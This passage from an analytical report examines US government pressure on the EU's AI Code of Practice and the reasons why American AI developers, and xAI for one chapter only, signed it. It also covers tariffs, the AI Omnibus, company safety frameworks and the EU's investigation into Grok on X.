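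A week after the threat, the State Department banned five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* links the sanctions to the dispute over X's fine. The best known of the five, former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, had overseen the AI Act as it passed into law, but he left the Commission in September 2024, just as work on the Code was starting. The five were associated with rules on online content, and none of them was among the experts who drafted the Code.

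### The investigation Trump announced in July 2026

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump's emergency tariffs were unlawful. According to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), the administration then turned to Section 301 to rebuild them. It could therefore use Section 301 both to replace the lost tariffs and to punish countries for rules it disliked.

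For a while the US government negotiated instead. Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, confirmed in April that the US and the EU were discussing the Digital Markets Act (DMA) "really for the first time ever". His remark is quoted in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours action against the DMA.

The talks deteriorated in July. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a letter from members of Congress asking for a Section 301 investigation into the DMA and DSA. Two days after that report, on 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million. It found that Google had broken the DMA by favouring its own travel and shopping services in search results and by stopping app developers from advertising other ways to pay (Engadget, *Trump threatens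 EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*).

Greer responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), complaining that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". On 24 July Trump wrote that his administration would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" into the robbing of American companies. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that a substantial tariff would follow.

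Some supporters took this as the start of the investigation, but a post by the president doesn't open one. The law requires USTR to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and to give the public a chance to comment. Covington's lawyers, writing in August, mentioned the investigation only as something USTR "may initiate". The Congressional Research Service updated its list on 2 November and counted six investigations since Trump returned to office. They concerned:

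- Brazil's digital trade rules and various other practices
- China's compliance with an earlier trade deal
- excess industrial capacity in 16 economies
- the failure of 60 economies to ban or block goods made with forced labour
- intellectual property in Vietnam
- drug prices in Germany

None was about the EU's digital rules. On 28 November a Townhall opinion column, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging Trump to formally open the investigation, so he almost certainly had not opened it four months after announcing it.

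Procedure doesn't explain the delay, since USTR issued its findings in the forced-labour investigations only 82 days after opening them. It opened the Brazilian case at Trump's direction in July 2025, and a 25% tariff took effect a year later. The administration seems to have held the European investigation back, perhaps because a threat was more useful in the DMA talks than a tariff that could break the Turnberry deal. Or Trump may have lost interest. South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026) notes that he has carried out some tariff threats and retreated from others.

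Since there is no notice, no official text includes or excludes the AI Act. Trump's complaint was about fines, and he made it nine days before the Commission could fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models. The lawmakers had named the DMA and DSA, and Greer had named the DMA and "other actions". But "robbing" American companies is a broad description that would fit a large AI Act fine on an American developer as well as it fit the Google fine.

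### The court case and the November tariffs

In September 2026 the Justice Department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's challenge to its fine. According to International Business Times, this was the first time the US government had tried to intervene in a case about DSA enforcement. Before it could take part, the court had to decide whether Washington had enough of a legal interest in the case. By then X was already complying with the decision it was challenging. In July the Commission had accepted X's plan for remedying the violations, Gulf News reported.

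On 25 November, USTR proposed tariffs on imports from 14 economies, including the EU, at headline rates of 20% to 40%. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026) gives the official ground as excess industrial capacity, meaning subsidies and other policies that lead factories to produce more than buyers want. USTR had opened its investigation into excess capacity in March, four months before the Google fine, although the tariffs at first looked like the punishment Trump had promised.

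The tariffs therefore had no stated link to digital rules, and they would keep the EU's rate within the 15% cap it had already accepted at Turnberry. They were also not yet in force, because USTR could not apply them before a public hearing scheduled for 25 January 2027. *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (Frankl, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who denied that Europe was a source of structural overcapacity and expected the Americans to respect the cap.

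Greer joined EU trade ministers by video on 30 November. ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026) reports that they discussed overcapacity and an American bill that would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, acknowledged afterwards that the United States had committed to the 15% cap. A separate tariff over digital fines could put that commitment in doubt, so both sides have a reason to avoid one.

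### Washington's case

The American complaint is strongest on the DMA. Greer calculated that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2% of the EU's budget, a larger "contribution" than many member states make. He also argued that the Commission's demands about Android and Google Search threatened users' privacy and amounted to forcing Google to hand over technology. The Townhall column quotes France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, calling a Google fine "a new revenue stream". If European ministers talk about fines that way, Americans understandably suspect a motive other than fair competition.

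The Commission has consistently rejected the charge of discrimination. The DMA applies to the largest platforms, and most of those are American, so even an impartial regulator would fine mainly American companies. The companies' nationality therefore isn't enough to show bias, though some fines could still be unfair or the thresholds set in the wrong place.

A similar argument can be made against the Code, though Washington has emphasized it less. The Code's safety chapter applies to only a few developers, and most of the leading ones are American. A European regulator would therefore receive confidential reports on the risks and security of the most advanced American technology, under rules that American voters had no say in. A US government could reasonably dislike that even if it thought the rules sensible.

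The charge of discrimination is weaker here, because the threshold for systemic risk applies to French and Chinese models as much as to American ones. The complaint that the rules are burdensome is easier to defend. Much of the industry, including the trade body CCIA Europe, was already making it when the mission repeated it in its letter.

### Whether signing carried a penalty at home

None of these measures barred companies from signing the Code or penalised them for doing so. The tariffs were aimed at European goods, the visa bans at individual Europeans, and the December threat at European service companies. The administration said Brussels was forcing American companies to sign, so penalising them would have punished companies it saw as victims.

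Washington directed all its public pressure at Europe, so American developers could sign the Code without defying any public instruction from their government. A company might still have worried about annoying the White House, and private conversations leave no public record.

### What changed between the drafts

The Code became less strict while Washington was objecting to it, though some of the changes came before the letter. Fortune reported that the first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk that companies had to assess. The second draft dropped the word "disinformation" but kept large-scale manipulation that endangered democratic values, such as interference in elections. Both drafts also included large-scale discrimination. The third draft listed risks to democracy and fundamental rights only "for potential consideration".

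Brando Benifei and other legislators protested in a letter to the Commission. Benifei told Fortune that there was pressure from the United States and that it would be naive to try to satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough". He was well placed to judge the mood in Brussels, but his opinion isn't evidence of what influenced the drafters.

The mission's letter came between the third draft and the final text. The main changes from one to the other were these:

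| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments on safety and security | 16 | 10 |
| Risks to fundamental rights | Companies may consider them | Companies must check whether their model poses them |
| Protection for employees who report risks | A commitment of its own | An example of a healthy risk culture |
| Measures on copyright | 6 | 5 |
| Outside evaluators for systemic-risk models | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |

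The fall from 16 commitments to 10 exaggerates the difference, because the drafters merged several of them. Outside evaluation, for instance, is no longer a separate commitment but is still required. The Code did lose substance when the drafters weakened protection for employees and dropped a copyright measure that would have required companies to make reasonable efforts to find out how suppliers of ready-made datasets had collected protected works.

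The Code moved the other way on fundamental rights. The final text again requires companies to look for risks to these rights, though they aren't among the four risks that every company must assess in full. This change brought the Code closer to what Benifei's group wanted and further from what an administration complaining of excessive burdens would have asked for.

It's therefore hard to attribute any particular change to the US government, because its letter is secret and American companies were asking for similar cuts. An Alphabet executive had complained in February about the provisions on copyright and outside testing, and the drafters kept most of both. American pressure may have helped people in the Commission who already wanted a simpler text. But the Commission still published the Code and found it adequate, which the mission had tried to prevent for the version it saw.

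### European lobbying and the AI Omnibus

European companies also lobbied against the AI Act, and in one respect they asked for more than the US mission is known to have. In early July 2025, more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter calling for a two-year pause covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the Code later that month.

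The American and European lobbies are not always easy to tell apart. CCIA Europe represents technology companies in Brussels, including several American ones, and American and European companies often wanted the same delays. But the European companies had their own argument, that the rules would hold Europe back in a technology where it was already behind. Member governments found that easier to accept than a complaint from Washington.

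The Commission justified the high-risk delay in its Digital Omnibus proposal on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. It moved them to two later dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices

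The Omnibus loosened the Act but also added a ban on using AI to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models or their enforcement date. The Commission had even proposed giving the AI Office more authority by putting it in charge of AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

The EU's postponement of some duties is hard to explain as a concession to Washington. The postponed duties apply to many European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as to American companies. If the EU had wanted to placate the Trump administration, it would more naturally have delayed the duties it left on schedule, which apply to a small group of developers, most of the leading ones American.

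## Why most large American developers signed in full

In May 2025, a few weeks after the US mission sent its letter, an AI Office official told Euronews that American companies were still "very proactive" about the Code and did not seem to be "pulling back because of a change in the administration" (Kroet, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

The official had an interest in saying so. The Code was already late, it would have achieved little without the largest developers, and talk of an American walkout might have led others to leave. The official was also describing how companies behaved during the drafting, when a company would have worked hard on the text whether it hoped to sign the Code or only wanted to weaken it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, had just published a report suggesting that large technology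 companies had pressed the Commission to water down the Code. The Commission replied that all participants had an equal opportunity to take part.

Still, the official could not say whether companies were likely to sign. Someone who only wanted to promote the Code would probably have tried to suggest that they were, so the testimony is fairly good evidence that American companies kept taking part under Trump. It doesn't explain why they signed two months later.

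### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI was the first American company to commit. About a day after publication, its spokesman told reporters that the company was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. By the evening of 11 July it had announced that it intended to sign, second among the leading developers after Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Most providers had reportedly received the final draft before the public did, so OpenAI may have had more time to review it than these dates suggest.

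OpenAI made its signing conditional on the AI Board approving the current version of the Code in its adequacy assessment. This protected the company from committing to a text that might still change.

OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* discusses business more than safety. OpenAI described EU member states as among its top markets for subscribers, business customers and developers who build on its models. The company also used the announcement to launch a European expansion. It had applied to join consortiums for the EU's AI Gigafactories, a programme to build large computing sites, and it wanted to work with governments on schools, public services and funds for start-ups. These plans depended on the goodwill of European governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board.

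OpenAI had mild reservations, mostly expressed on behalf of others. It wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups and complained that regulation had too often been the focus of attention in Europe. It also asked the EU to assess how its rules affect the supply of energy and training data. The mention of training data was the closest it came to an objection about copyright.

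Anthropic followed on 21 July, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and put more emphasis on safety. Anthropic wrote that the frameworks the Code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it has explained since 2023 how it assesses and protects against catastrophic risks. It had already called for rules requiring developers to document how they handle such risks, and it regarded the Code as a baseline. It also had commercial reasons to sign, and named the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the European Parliament among its users.

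Anthropic's main reservation was about flexibility. It had revised its own policy several times and thought rules should also be able to change with the technology. It cited a recent update clarifying which attackers it has to stop under ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models. The Code limits this kind of revision, because a signatory can't exclude insiders or outside hacking groups from the attackers it guards against.

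### Google's objections

Google announced its decision on 30 July, two days before the Commission published the list. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said he hoped the Code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools. He cited an estimate that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to the European economy by 2034. He acknowledged the final version was better for innovation than the early drafts but warned that the AI Act and the Code could still slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

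Walker named three problems without identifying the provisions he meant. The contents of the Code suggest what he probably had in mind:

- **Departures from EU copyright law.** EU law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved those rights. Google may think some of the Code's copyright rules go beyond this. It has more at stake than most developers because its search engine also depends on crawling the web.
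- **Steps that slow approvals.** The Code doesn't require a licence, so Walker more likely meant the time it takes to test a model and write the Model Report.
- **Requirements that expose trade secrets.** The Model Report contains detailed test results and development plans. Google's competitors wouldn't normally see these, but a leak could be damaging.

Alphabet had already raised some of this during the drafting but did not get most of what it wanted. CCIA Europe, a trade body that Agence Europe says includes Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, called the Code disproportionate the day after it came out, but Google and Amazon then signed it.

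Walker's wording helps explain why Google signed despite its objections. He criticized the Act as well as the Code, and refusing to sign would not have freed Google from the Act. He also said the three problems "could" harm European AI, depending on how the AI Office applied the rules. Google promised to work with the office to keep the Code proportionate and to be "an active voice" for innovation, so it treated signing as a way to continue the argument. It also mentioned that other American developers were signing, so it knew it would not be the only one.

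### Microsoft, Amazon and the business suppliers

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said on 18 July that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents. *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (Foo, 2025) quotes him as welcoming "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry". Microsoft confirmed its decision on 31 July. Nanna-Louise Linde, who runs its European government affairs, wanted to build trust in Microsoft's models, support the European AI industry and demonstrate the company's "long-standing compliance with EU law". Her one reservation, quoted by CIO Dive (2025), was about the AI Act, which Microsoft had to follow whether or not it signed the code. She said the Act is complex and would benefit from simplification.

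The European Commission lists Amazon and IBM as signatories to every chapter but doesn't give their reasons, so their motives have to be inferred from what they sell. Both supply AI to other businesses, Amazon mainly through its cloud service, which offers its own models and those of several other developers.

The smaller suppliers referred to customers more explicitly. ServiceNow said its signature gave customers confidence in its AI product, Now Assist, and described the Code as a structured way to meet some of the Act's requirements. Reynolds (2025), Writer's general counsel, argued in *WRITER signs on to the EU's Code of Practice* that "balanced and practical rules" help people trust AI while leaving companies free to innovate.

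OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not mention Washington's opposition in their announcements, which is not surprising because they were addressing European governments and customers. But Google and Microsoft announced their decisions a week after the White House had criticised burdensome AI rules in its AI Action Plan, so that criticism evidently did not stop them from signing.

### The AI Act applied either way

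The simplest explanation is that the AI Act already applied, and signing the code was one of two ways to comply with it. A company could avoid the Act's duties only by keeping its models out of the EU, and OpenAI would have given up a lot of business by doing so if member states were among its top markets.

The companies themselves gave a version of this explanation. OpenAI described the Code as a framework for complying with the Act, and Linde described Microsoft's signature as a demonstration of compliance. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The companies didn't cite smaller fines as a reason for signing, though their lawyers were very likely aware of the possibility. Signing didn't prevent scrutiny altogether, since OpenAI and Anthropic still received requests for information in August 2026.

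Washington could ask companies to reject the Code, but it could not release them from the Act. A company that refused to sign would still have had to do most of the same work, with less certainty about whether it had done it properly.

The Act doesn't explain why the companies made different choices, because it applies to Meta as well. Meta's refusal weakens the administration's claim that Brussels forced American companies to sign. Companies had to comply with the Act, and it gave them an incentive to use the Code, but they could choose another method.

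### Existing safety work made signing cheaper

OpenAI and Anthropic suggest they were already doing much of what the Code requires. OpenAI wrote that signing "reinforces" measures it had developed over several years. It pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy for severe risks, and to system cards, the reports it publishes with major models about their abilities, limits and the risks it tested for.

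OpenAI and Anthropic had their own frameworks before the final Code was published. In a comparison of the Code's measures with developers' policies, Future of Life Institute (2025) used a version of OpenAI's framework from 15 April 2025 and a version of Anthropic's from 14 May. The companies had seen drafts of the Code by then and may have written parts of these versions with it in mind, but each had published its first framework in 2023, before the drafting began.

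Signing probably placed only a small burden on the companies, partly because the experts who drafted the Code had drawn on what the companies were already doing. OpenAI claimed that its safety work had helped inform "the development of a workable Code". The Code's basic procedure for assessing risks closely resembles the one in the companies' own policies. A developer that had helped shape such practices would find the Code easier to accept than one without them.

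But existing safety work can't fully explain why these developers signed. Meta had a safety framework too, and the version in the Future of Life Institute's comparison is dated 14 July 2025, four days before Meta announced its refusal to sign. Safety policies also don't make the Copyright chapter easier to comply with. Google had strong complaints about copyright but signed that chapter too, so it must have had other reasons.

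The argument is also less relevant to ServiceNow and Writer. If neither had a systemic-risk model, the most demanding chapter placed few or no duties on them, so signing added little burden.

### Business customers want suppliers that comply

A bank that builds a service on someone else's model needs information from the developer to understand its own legal position. The bank may not be able to judge whether the developer's copyright policy or safety tests are good enough, but it can easily check whether the developer has signed the Code. Signing may therefore help a developer win business even if it changes little about the model.

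ServiceNow gives this reason most directly, and Microsoft and Writer come close to it when they talk about trust. It also fits the pattern of signatures better than the previous two explanations. All eight American companies listed as signing the full code sell AI to businesses. Meta, by contrast, mostly gave its models away for download in 2025, so it had fewer model customers to reassure.

There isn't much direct evidence that customers asked for signatures, though. CIO Dive mentions a survey by the software company Acrolinx in which nearly three-quarters of senior leaders said that inconsistent terminology and phrasing made compliance harder. This suggests that customers might welcome a common standard, but the respondents weren't choosing between a supplier that had signed and one that hadn't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't name any customer in their announcements that made signing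 a condition of a contract.

OpenAI's important customers also included governments. While it was deciding whether to sign, it was asking them to support data centres and bring ChatGPT into schools and public services. Refusing to sign could have made those conversations harder. OpenAI didn't describe signing as a condition of working with governments, but it openly connected the two by calling the Code a "springboard" for its infrastructure campaign.

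### Signing gives companies a say

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all mentioned working with the AI Office. Smith linked this to signing most clearly, because he welcomed the office's engagement with industry while explaining why Microsoft would probably sign. Anthropic promised to help keep the Code "robust and responsive" as the technology changed.

None of them said outright that it signed to influence enforcement. That motive is an inference, but a reasonable one, since many of the Code's terms are vague and Google's objections depended on how the AI Office would apply them. Signatories later got a regular forum in the Signatory Taskforce, but it's less clear whether they expected one in July 2025 or how much influence it gives them.

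Companies could also influence the rules without signing. They had already obtained changes during the drafting, and Google thanked the EU for the chance to comment. Anthropic pointed to another route, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops shared methods for testing models. The Code defines best practice partly by what leading developers accept, so methods that the Forum's members agree on could become part of the standard the AI Office uses to judge them.

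Influence was thus probably an added benefit for companies that already had reasons to sign. It may have mattered more to Google, which had the most specific complaints and promised to keep pressing them.

### What OpenAI changed after signing

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of what it did under the Code. It released *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to impose fines. Most of the safety practices the paper describes were old. They included testing models before release, publishing system cards, bringing in outside testers and maintaining the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. The company's announcement a year earlier had named all of these, except pre-release testing in general, as things it was already doing.

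OpenAI's account covered transparency, safety and security but did not mention the Copyright chapter, which OpenAI had also signed. OpenAI may still have followed that chapter, but a newspaper could not learn from the account how the company had changed its handling of copyrighted articles.

The main new item was the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had released in May. OpenAI (2026) described it as an explanation of how its practices align with the Code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of OpenAI's approach, and the new document applied the relevant parts to these legal requirements. Some parts of the new document are therefore existing practice under a new name, while others follow one or both of the new sets of rules.

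| Part of OpenAI's framework | Most likely origin |
|---|---|
| Levels of cyber and biological capability | OpenAI's earlier policy |
| Threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | California's law |
| Yearly review of the framework | California's law and the Code |
| Harmful manipulation as a category of risk | The Code |
| Decision every six months on whether to update a Model Report | The Code |
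| Oversight of systemic risk by the board of OpenAI Ireland | The Code and the AI Act |

The last three rows are the best evidence that OpenAI changed its practices because of European rules. OpenAI Ireland is legally the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU, and its directors now oversee those risks for EU purposes. The six-monthly decision follows the Code so closely that it includes the same exceptions. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't followed the Code, it must write and carry out a plan to correct this.

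These changes concern who is responsible for a model and when they must review it again. They could matter if a model becomes more dangerous after release, for instance because OpenAI connects it to new tools. But nothing in the framework shows that the Code has made OpenAI delay or withhold a model.

OpenAI has only begun to address harmful manipulation. Its framework has tables of capability levels for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code requires signatories to define measurable levels for all four risks. The public summary doesn't meet this requirement, though the confidential version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

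The Code also requires external evaluation unless an exception applies, but OpenAI wrote only that it "may" seek help from independent experts. Again, OpenAI may do more in practice than it publicly promises.

### What Anthropic, Microsoft and Google did

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented as a response to SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On a page about its commitments, Anthropic says the framework covers SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Those could include the Code, but SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish a framework of this kind even if it had never signed the Code.

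Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which it rewrote in 2026. OpenAI similarly separates its Preparedness Framework from its Frontier Governance Framework. Each company can therefore set itself higher standards than the law requires, and later lower them without necessarily changing what it has promised regulators.

There is less evidence about Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute's comparison doesn't include it, but Linde's description of signing as a demonstration of "long-standing compliance" suggests that Microsoft didn't expect to change much.

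Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, less than two months after Google signed the Code. The new version added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it covers. Manipulation is also one of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to address, so the timing suggests that the Code played a part. But Google DeepMind had already been researching manipulation and might have added it anyway.

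Google and OpenAI together provide stronger evidence of the Code's influence than either does alone. Both added manipulation as a risk in a safety document after signing, and California's law can't explain these additions because manipulation isn't among the catastrophic risks it covers.

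## Why xAI signed only the safety and security chapter

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, announced its decision on 31 July 2025, the day before the Commission published its first list of signatories. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes the statement, which xAI posted on Musk's social network X. The company wrote that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It complained that other parts of the AI Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

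The statement didn't name the Transparency chapter or any particular requirement. Reuters asked xAI whether it would sign the other two chapters but got no reply outside business hours.

### What xAI accepted and what it left out

xAI accepted ten of the Code's twelve commitments, including the ones that take the most work. The two it declined correspond to duties that every provider has, even a start-up with one small model. If the company had simply wanted to do as little as possible, this would be an odd choice.

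xAI must show by other adequate means that it meets its transparency and copyright obligations. It still needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, and EU copyright law requires it to respect rights reservations. It avoids only the Code's more specific commitments, such as giving rightsholders a contact for complaints.

The Act tells providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce severe risks but explains little about how, so an accepted method is valuable. Providers need such a method less when writing a copyright policy. xAI didn't give this as its reason for signing only the safety chapter, but a company that disliked most of the Code could still have found that chapter useful.

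### Copyright exposure

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, discloses that the company is defending a lawsuit over the alleged use of copyrighted works to train its models, and warns investors that others could follow. A company facing such lawsuits might hesitate to make detailed promises about copyright, since rightsholders could compare its conduct with each promise.

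But the prospectus appeared ten months after xAI's decision and doesn't give a date for the lawsuit. It also describes intellectual property disputes as frequent among AI companies, so xAI's exposure was not unusual. Google signed the Code's copyright chapter even though it also objected to the rules in it.

xAI may have had less reason than Google to put such objections aside. SpaceX acknowledges that its AI products have a limited number of customers compared with those of some competitors. With fewer customers to reassure, xAI would have gained less from signing the Copyright chapter, and even a modest legal worry could have decided the matter.

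### The California lawsuit

xAI's objection to disclosure is easier to document. On 29 December 2025 it sued to overturn AB 2013, a California law on training data that took effect three days later. According to Goodwin (2026), the law requires developers to post summaries of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have made available since January 2022. The summaries must cover 12 categories of information.

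xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that datasets are valuable because competitors can't see them. If a rival learned which sources had made Grok better at mathematics, for example, it could buy the same ones without paying for the experiments that identified them. IAPP lists the constitutional grounds as the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process.

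On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while the case continued (PPC Land, 2026). He objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

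On the other side, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents a brief arguing that transparency laws can break large developers' monopoly on information about their own systems. The advocacy group CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026, according to its page on the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

CAIDP also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters, were already working to comply with the California law. xAI resisted both the law and those chapters. This suggests that xAI objects to disclosing how it trains its models regardless of who asks, and that its complaint about the Code wasn't simply hostility to the EU.

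The lawsuit doesn't fully explain why xAI left the other chapters unsigned, though. The European rule most like California's is the public summary of training content, which xAI must publish whether or not it signs. Competitors wouldn't normally see most of the documentation under the Transparency chapter. xAI also sued five months after it made its choice, so the lawsuit is good evidence of the company's general attitude but weaker evidence of what it was thinking in July.

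### Musk's views on AI risk

Disclosure and copyright can explain why xAI declined the other chapters, but Musk's views may help explain why it signed this one. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to take safety measures. The governor vetoed the bill, but after Musk's public support for it and for the pause, it would have been awkward for his company to reject a chapter about catastrophic risks.

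Musk's falling-out with Trump in 2025 over the president's tax and spending bill may also have made Washington's opposition to the Code less important to him. However, *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the two men had apparently calmed their dispute by September 2026, when Musk attended a state dinner at the White House. xAI was still on the Commission's list that month. If the quarrel had been the main reason for signing, one might have expected the company to withdraw once it eased.

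### What xAI did about safety

xAI published a safety policy in August 2025, within weeks of announcing that it would sign. The timing suits the Code, which requires a safety framework, but xAI had already released a draft in February, so the Code can't be the only reason for it.

Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI soon violated the policy by releasing a model called Grok Code Fast 1. The report cites company documents, which makes its finding harder to dismiss than an outsider's low opinion of the policy. It also mentions AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks developers' safety practices.

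xAI may not have broken the Code. The safety chapter covers systemic-risk models, and a specialised coding model might fall outside that group or qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The AI Office had also promised to be patient with signatories during the first year. But if the chapter did cover the model, xAI would have to record the violation when it next reviewed whether it had followed its framework. Under a purely voluntary policy, it could have ignored the problem or quietly changed the rule.

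xAI's staffing raises a broader doubt. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites press reporting on internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. She contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. Other employees may have worked on safety without belonging to the team. Still, three people would struggle to test a new flagship model for all four of the Code's compulsory risks, even with outside help.

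Musk may well be sincere about AI risk, but if the reported figure is close to right, xAI did not have much of a safety organisation when it signed the Code's most demanding chapter. Its signature is stronger evidence that it was willing to make these commitments than that it could meet them.

### The investigation into Grok on X

In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA) rather than the AI Act. The investigation targets X, the social network into which Musk's company had built Grok.

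On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then asked the chatbot to undress real women and children in photographs, and X didn't restrict the feature until 8 January. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that this produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

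The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform in the EU. According to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*, very large platforms must assess a new feature before launch if it significantly changes their risks, and the Commission wants to know whether X did this for Grok and submitted the assessment. At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

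Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* notes that the Commission had asked X in September 2025, before the images appeared, about antisemitic posts from Grok's account. When X limited some of Grok's functions to paying subscribers, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said this changed nothing.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. If the Commission accepted X's omission, other platforms could also leave their riskiest features out of their reports. In early December 2026 she still described the investigation as undecided.

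It's easy to confuse this case with the Code because both laws use the term "systemic risk". Under the DSA, however, the term covers harm that spreads through a very large platform, such as illegal content. The same chatbot can fall under both laws, and a third one protects personal data:

| Law | What it examines in Grok's case | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with the Code as a guide | The model's severe risks, documentation and copyright policy | AI Office |
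| Digital Services Act | How X assessed and reduced the risks of offering Grok on its platform | Commission, with Ireland's media regulator |
| General Data Protection Regulation | How the company used Europeans' personal data, including children's | Irish Data Protection Commission |

The last row refers to an inquiry that the Irish authority opened in February 2026, according to SpaceX's prospectus. xAI's signature has no legal effect on that inquiry or on the DSA case. X would have had the same platform duties if xAI had signed the whole Code or none of it. The AI Office could not yet enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models when the images appeared. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) cites the Grok case as an example of the Commission using its other digital laws against risks from generative AI.

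The Code could apply to the same events only through its reporting requirement. Sexualised images aren't among its four compulsory risks, but if Grok's model caused a serious breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, xAI would have had 15 days to send the AI Office a first report. That report would be separate from anything X had to file under the DSA.

The AI Omnibus's ban on AI systems that generate such images took effect on 2 December 2026, so a similar episode could now lead to a case under the AI Act itself, whether or not the company had signed the Code.

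### The signature after SpaceX bought xAI

xAI's position on the Code apparently didn't change after SpaceX acquired it. *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand* reports that SpaceX later renamed the business SpaceXAI. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission still listed the company as "xAI", with the same note about it signing only one chapter, so the Commission seems to have regarded the signature as still valid.

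SpaceX has more to lose than xAI did from a dispute with either government. US federal agencies provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. It still kept its signature on part of a text the administration had opposed. The Justice Department has supported Musk's companies in two court cases, according to Cook and Chan, but one is about X's earlier DSA fine and the other is about gas turbines at an American data centre.

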